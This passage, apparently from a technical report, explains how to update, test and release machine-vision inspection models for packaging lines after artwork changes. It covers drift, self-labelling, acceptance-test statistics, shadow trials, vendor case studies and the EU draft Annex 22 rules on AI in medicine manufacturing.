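A plant could let the system learn from each day's production instead of waiting for a person to start an update. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, the 2026 benchmark study mentioned earlier, is about this kind of updating under slow drift. A method that handles slow drift may still fail on new artwork, which arrives all at once.

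The simplest way to update the memory bank is to add every can that passes. Suppose wear on a machine moves one feature by 0.1 an hour, good cans normally score up to 0.8, and cans fail above 1.5. With a fixed bank, the first good cans fail after about seven hours. If the system replaces the bank's contents every hour with newly passed cans, the score never rises much above 0.9 and the cans keep passing.

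This is useful if the drift is harmless, but after 50 hours the feature has moved by 5, as far as the tear moved it in the earlier example. If the drift had come from a label slowly fading, the system would have learned to accept faded labels without raising an alarm. To prevent this, the plant could keep the approved pictures as a second, fixed reference and have the system trigger a human check when the updated bank has moved too far from them.

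After an abrupt redesign, every new can scores 6, so none passes and none enters the bank. The system keeps rejecting them indefinitely, however often it updates itself. Without intervention, it can adapt to a slow deterioration that it should report, but not to an approved redesign.

### Learning from the system's own labels

Classifiers face a related problem when they train on their own verdicts, a practice known as *self-labelling*. It avoids the cost of human labels, but the model may learn its own mistakes. The 2024 system of Abbassi and colleagues was an early attempt to control this risk in factory inspection, using the two filters already described. One update works as follows:

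1. The classifier judges recent production pictures, and the software discards those with low confidence.
2. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short code, summarises the content of the remaining pictures, and histograms summarise their pixel values. The software discards pictures whose summaries differ too much from the original training data.
3. The classifier trains further on the remaining pictures, with its own verdicts as the labels.
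4. The software checks the updated model on a mixture of recent and original pictures, so that it doesn't lose what it had already learned.

In the tests on popsicle sticks and glass bottles, the updates improved performance on production data by up to 14% without lowering it on the original validation data. The earlier figure of fewer than 9% is the share of wrong labels that survived both filters, not the share of training pictures with wrong labels. If 100 of 1,000 pictures had wrong labels and the filters kept 600 pictures, fewer than nine of those 600, or less than 1.5%, would have wrong labels.

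The two filters handle new artwork differently. In the earlier example, the classifier rejected good cans with a silver flash at 98% confidence, so the confidence filter would keep their images. If nothing else removed them, the next update would strengthen the classifier's mistaken association between silver and tearing. The drift filter would probably discard the images because their content and pixel values differ so much from the training data. This would protect the model from the wrong labels, but it would also remove the images the model could use to learn the new design.

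A redesign might produce 72,000 wrong labels in an hour. If the drift filter missed 9% of them, the published rate, about 6,500 would get through. That rate comes from tests in which only some labels were wrong, and a completely new can label may be easier to filter out than the changes in those tests. Still, the plant should suspend self-labelling as soon as the redesign alarm goes off.

The discarded pictures are worth keeping. By confirming once that the new artwork is approved, a person can remove the main reason to distrust thousands of them. The plant can then choose a few hundred for the new model, though someone still has to check those for damage.

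## Testing and releasing a planned design change

A plant can do most of this work before the first new can reaches the camera. A redesign passes through a designer, an approver and a printer, so the company knows about it well in advance, even if nobody tells the people who run the inspection system. One remedy is to have the ordering software block any order for an artwork version that has no released inspection model. A planner can then deal with the missing model before production starts, which avoids 1,200 false rejects a minute on the line.

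### Two companies with frequent changes

The margarine producer mentioned earlier has five plants and sells about 400 combinations of packaging and recipe. Vision Systems Design quotes John Dunlop of Bytronic, which installed the cameras, as saying that one site dealt with "one change every day". For each change, the staff have to choose the colour of the light and the camera's exposure. Red Christmas decorations, for example, show up badly under red light. Bytronic wrote a routine that photographs the packaging with different settings, and the staff pick the settings that give the best images.

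The printed lids and tubs arrive in stacks, and the operators can see only the top and bottom of each stack. Before the cameras were installed, they took one product off the line every 15 minutes and checked it by hand. The producer has had no complaints or returned products from supermarkets since then. This suggests that few wrong packs reach them, but supermarkets wouldn't know about good tubs that stopped the line. The article gives no false-reject figure and describes no acceptance test.

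Federal Package, a contract manufacturer near Minneapolis, wanted to avoid adjusting the camera at all. It fills deodorant containers for the brand Native, and one line has handled at least 60 to 80 fragrances, each with its own printed label. According to Vision Systems Design's *Federal Package Uses Smart Camera System to Inspect Deodorant Products* (2024), the engineers trained two monochrome cameras on about 50 images in each of four categories (front good, front bad, back good and back bad). The total of about 200 images would be roughly three per fragrance if they covered every fragrance. Noah Leuer, the engineering manager, called the set-up "kind of intense" but said it then worked for many Native products.

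The company claims nearly 100% accuracy on this line but doesn't give the number of containers tested. Its marketing director said he had struggled a couple of times to see what was wrong with a rejected container. The camera may have caught faint flaws that he missed, or some of the rejects may have been false. On other lines, where the same type of camera inspects adhesive labels, it catches 80% of defects. Employees check those containers afterwards, so the company decided further tuning wasn't worth the time.

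Federal Package's approach makes new designs easy to introduce, but a camera that accepts dozens of labels may also accept the wrong one. The article mentions no check that the fragrance matches the order. A plant that copied this approach would need a separate check, such as a barcode scan.

Vendors say that even a separate model for each design takes little time. In Vision Systems Design's *Next-Gen Machine Vision* (2026), Yadav, an intern at the vendor SwitchOn, claims that a new product takes 45 minutes, compared with days or weeks for older methods. He also claims about 99.5% accuracy in real factories. That figure alone is little evidence that the method catches defects, because on the illustrative line, where one can in 1,000 is defective, a camera that passed every can would be 99.9% accurate. The article says that the method needs no defect images at any stage, but also that engineers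 set the threshold with "seeded" defects, which are defective samples prepared on purpose.

### From approved artwork to sample cans

Suppose the company in the example approves the green stripe as a permanent replacement for the red one. The approval record should state the artwork version, the launch date and what will happen to leftover red-striped cans. The company should send the record to the inspection engineer and the printer at the same time.

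The engineer then needs real cans, because a flat proof doesn't curve or reflect the lamp as a can does, and its colours may differ from those of the production press. The plant can order a short early print run, fill the cans and photograph them on the line at normal speed. With PatchCore, the engineer uses 200 good cans to build the new memory bank and another 200 to set the threshold (see the previous section). The acceptance test needs a third group of cans, because the engineer has already fitted the system to the first two.

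### How many cans to test

An acceptance test has to limit both the false rejects and the misses. Let f be the share of good cans that the system falsely rejects. If the errors are independent, the chance that n good cans all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the upper limit after a test without any false rejects:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the system accepts all 600 good cans, the limit on the false-reject rate is 0.5% at 95% confidence. A system with a false-reject rate of 0.5% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. The same formula gives a limit of 1% on the miss rate if the system catches all of 300 seeded defects. These limits equal the error rates assumed earlier for the illustrative line.

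A useless system could pass either test alone. The old memory bank rejects every green can, so it would catch all the torn and dented ones. If its threshold were raised far enough, it would accept all 600 good cans, but it would also accept the torn ones.

A test that allows no false rejects will often fail a good system. A system with an actual false-reject rate of 0.1% has only a 55% chance of accepting 600 good cans without an error. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the 0.5% limit.

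| False rejects allowed | Good cans in the test | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | 1,550 | 93% |

On this line, 1,550 cans take 78 seconds to fill and are worth $310, so the larger test is quick and cheap. The plant has to choose a row of the table before it starts testing. If it repeats the 600-can test with fresh cans until one test has no errors, a system at the 0.5% limit has about a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

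The calculation also assumes that the test cans resemble later production, so they should come from several rolls of labels and several shifts, like the pictures for the memory bank. Someone also has to determine which cans are really good. A person who examines only the rejected cans may be tempted to find a flaw in each, so it is better to mix them with some that passed and hide the system's verdicts.

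Seeded defects take more work because someone has to damage each can. At one minute per can, 300 cans take five hours. Sending 30 damaged cans past the camera ten times each doesn't replace testing 300 separate cans, because the ten results for one can are closely related. If the system catches the defects in all 30 cans, the test shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%.

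The limit also depends on the mixture of defects. Suppose the 300 cans are 60 each of tears, dents, misprints, leftover red cans and cans of other products. If the system catches them all, the 1% limit applies to that mixture, but the limit for tears alone is 4.9%. A 1% limit for each type would take 300 cans of each. That is easy for the red cans and the other products, which the plant already has in its warehouse. For tears and dents, the plant may have to accept a looser limit. Damage made by hand may also be easier to see than machine damage, and seeding more cans would not correct for that.

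### A trial without ejections

The next step is a trial in which the new model inspects real production but its verdicts have no effect. The software stores each picture and verdict, but the ejector does not act on the verdicts. They must also be kept out of the planning software, because a faulty model could otherwise trigger replacement orders.

The plant can start the trial before the launch by running the new model on red cans while the old model still controls the ejector, which hardly disrupts production. The new model should reject every red can, since red will be an error once the new design is in force. If it passes some, leftover red cans will get through after the launch.

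The first green cans need other protection because no tested system is removing the defective ones. The barcode check can stay active, and the cans can go on hold until the trial ends. In an hour, the new model should flag about 431 of the 72,000 cans. At five seconds per flagged can, one person could sort real defects from false rejects in 36 minutes. This would estimate the false-reject rate to within about 0.05 percentage points, far more precisely than the acceptance test. Splitting the hour into six ten-minute periods on different shifts would be even better, because labels and lighting would vary more.

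A trial is much worse at measuring misses. If the model works as expected, only one of the 71,569 cans it passes is defective, and a reviewer would have to look through tens of thousands to find it, so the trial can't replace the seeded defects. But it can expose faults outside the model. At 20 cans a second, a signal that arrives 50 milliseconds late would eject the next can instead of the bad one, and a reviewer could find the delay in a log of the signals before any good can is lost.

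When the trial succeeds, the held cans go past the camera again with the ejector switched on.

### Release and the way back

At release, an authorised person signs off on one package containing the artwork version, memory bank, threshold, lamp colour, exposure and controller settings. These have to change together. On the margarine lines, for example, the right model under the wrong colour of light could fail as badly as an old model.

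The plant should keep the previous package. When a new design is first released, though, returning to that package only helps if the plant also goes back to the old cans, so it shouldn't scrap its last red cans until the green package has worked for a while. Later updates to the green model are easier to reverse because the plant can return to an earlier green version.

If no red cans remain, the plant can slow the line and have people inspect the green ones. Occasional checks are a weak replacement for the camera, because at the margarine producer's old interval of 15 minutes, 18,000 cans would pass between checks on the illustrative line. If the plant decides in advance what triggers the fallback, such as a redesign alarm during the first order, a night supervisor doesn't have to make that decision alone.

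### When changes come every day

A site with a change every day can't spend five hours damaging packs to test each one. It can save effort by matching the test to what the change could affect. On the margarine lines, the main risk is a mismatched lid or tub. The plants already have hundreds of wrong combinations at hand, so a test with those would take little preparation.

A line like Federal Package's, which inspects 100 containers a minute, can check 600 good containers of a new fragrance in six minutes. Doing this for 80 fragrances would take eight hours in total, spread over years of launches. But spoiling 300 containers of every fragrance for testing would use up 24,000. The plant could instead add drips only to containers with the palest, darkest and busiest labels and assume that results for the others would fall somewhere in between. That assumption is reasonable but could be wrong,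 so a label unlike any of those should get its own test.

### What the EU's draft rules would require

The European Union has drafted rules on AI in medicine manufacturing that cover many of these steps. PIC/S, an international scheme for medicine inspectorates, worked on the draft with the EU. Its *Annex 22* applies to AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* concerns the manufacture of medicines and their active substances. The draft does not cover ordinary drinks or consumer packaging, so the illustrative line and the margarine plants would not have to follow it, though they could use it as a guide.

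The draft's clause on change control requires a manufacturer to document any change to the model, the system or the process, "including any change to physical objects the model is using as input", and to decide whether the model needs a new test. A new carton seems to count as such a change. The manufacturer may skip the test only with a full justification, which leaves room for lighter testing of minor changes.

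Manufacturers would also have to define measures of drift and check regularly whether the inputs still fall within the range for which they tested the model. They should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a verdict when its confidence is very low. This would not catch every redesign, because a classifier can be confident and wrong about new artwork, as the silver-flash example showed.

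The draft calls for acceptance criteria to be set before testing and to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The test set and each subgroup must be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, but the draft doesn't prescribe a number such as 300 or 600. Objects used in training generally must not be used in the final test, and the manufacturer must record how often it has used the test data, which would reveal repeated attempts. The draft advises against computer-generated test data, so using pictures with tears painted onto them would need a full justification. It also excludes models that keep learning during use, which rules out most of the continual updating described in the previous section.

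Human review can partly replace testing. If a model only advises a person and the manufacturer has tested it less thoroughly, the draft requires records of the review and monitoring of the person's performance. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output. A person can't realistically check 20 units a second, so a fast camera line would have to rely on full testing.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. The tool had learned from data from a sterile manufacturing site, and it rated every incident at a packaging site as medium or low. Each rating looked plausible to the people who approved it. Bhandari's team found the error only when they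 compared several months of ratings by site. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

The rules are not yet in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments in February 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final text to the Commission. According to Bhandari, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft as of 4 November 2026. Such dates can slip. GMP Publishing's *EMA* reports that the final revision of a related annex, Annex 15 on qualification and validation, has moved from December 2026 to April 2028.

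The draft's content may also change. It rules out generative AI and other models that can give different outputs for the same input, at least for critical uses. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for an expert workshop that began on 30 June 2026, includes the question of how the annex could accommodate such models and those that adapt during use. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering judging a model by its effect on patients and products instead of by its type. For now, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, AI in European medicine plants falls under the general provisions of Annex 11 on computerised systems, last substantively updated in 2011.

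US rules for medicine manufacturing don't specifically address AI either, according to Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026). The FDA has nevertheless begun to apply them to AI. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April warning letter to a drug maker that had used AI to write specifications, procedures and production records. In the letter, the FDA says that an authorised person in the company's quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The case didn't involve cameras, and according to the article, the FDA has not said how much review is enough.
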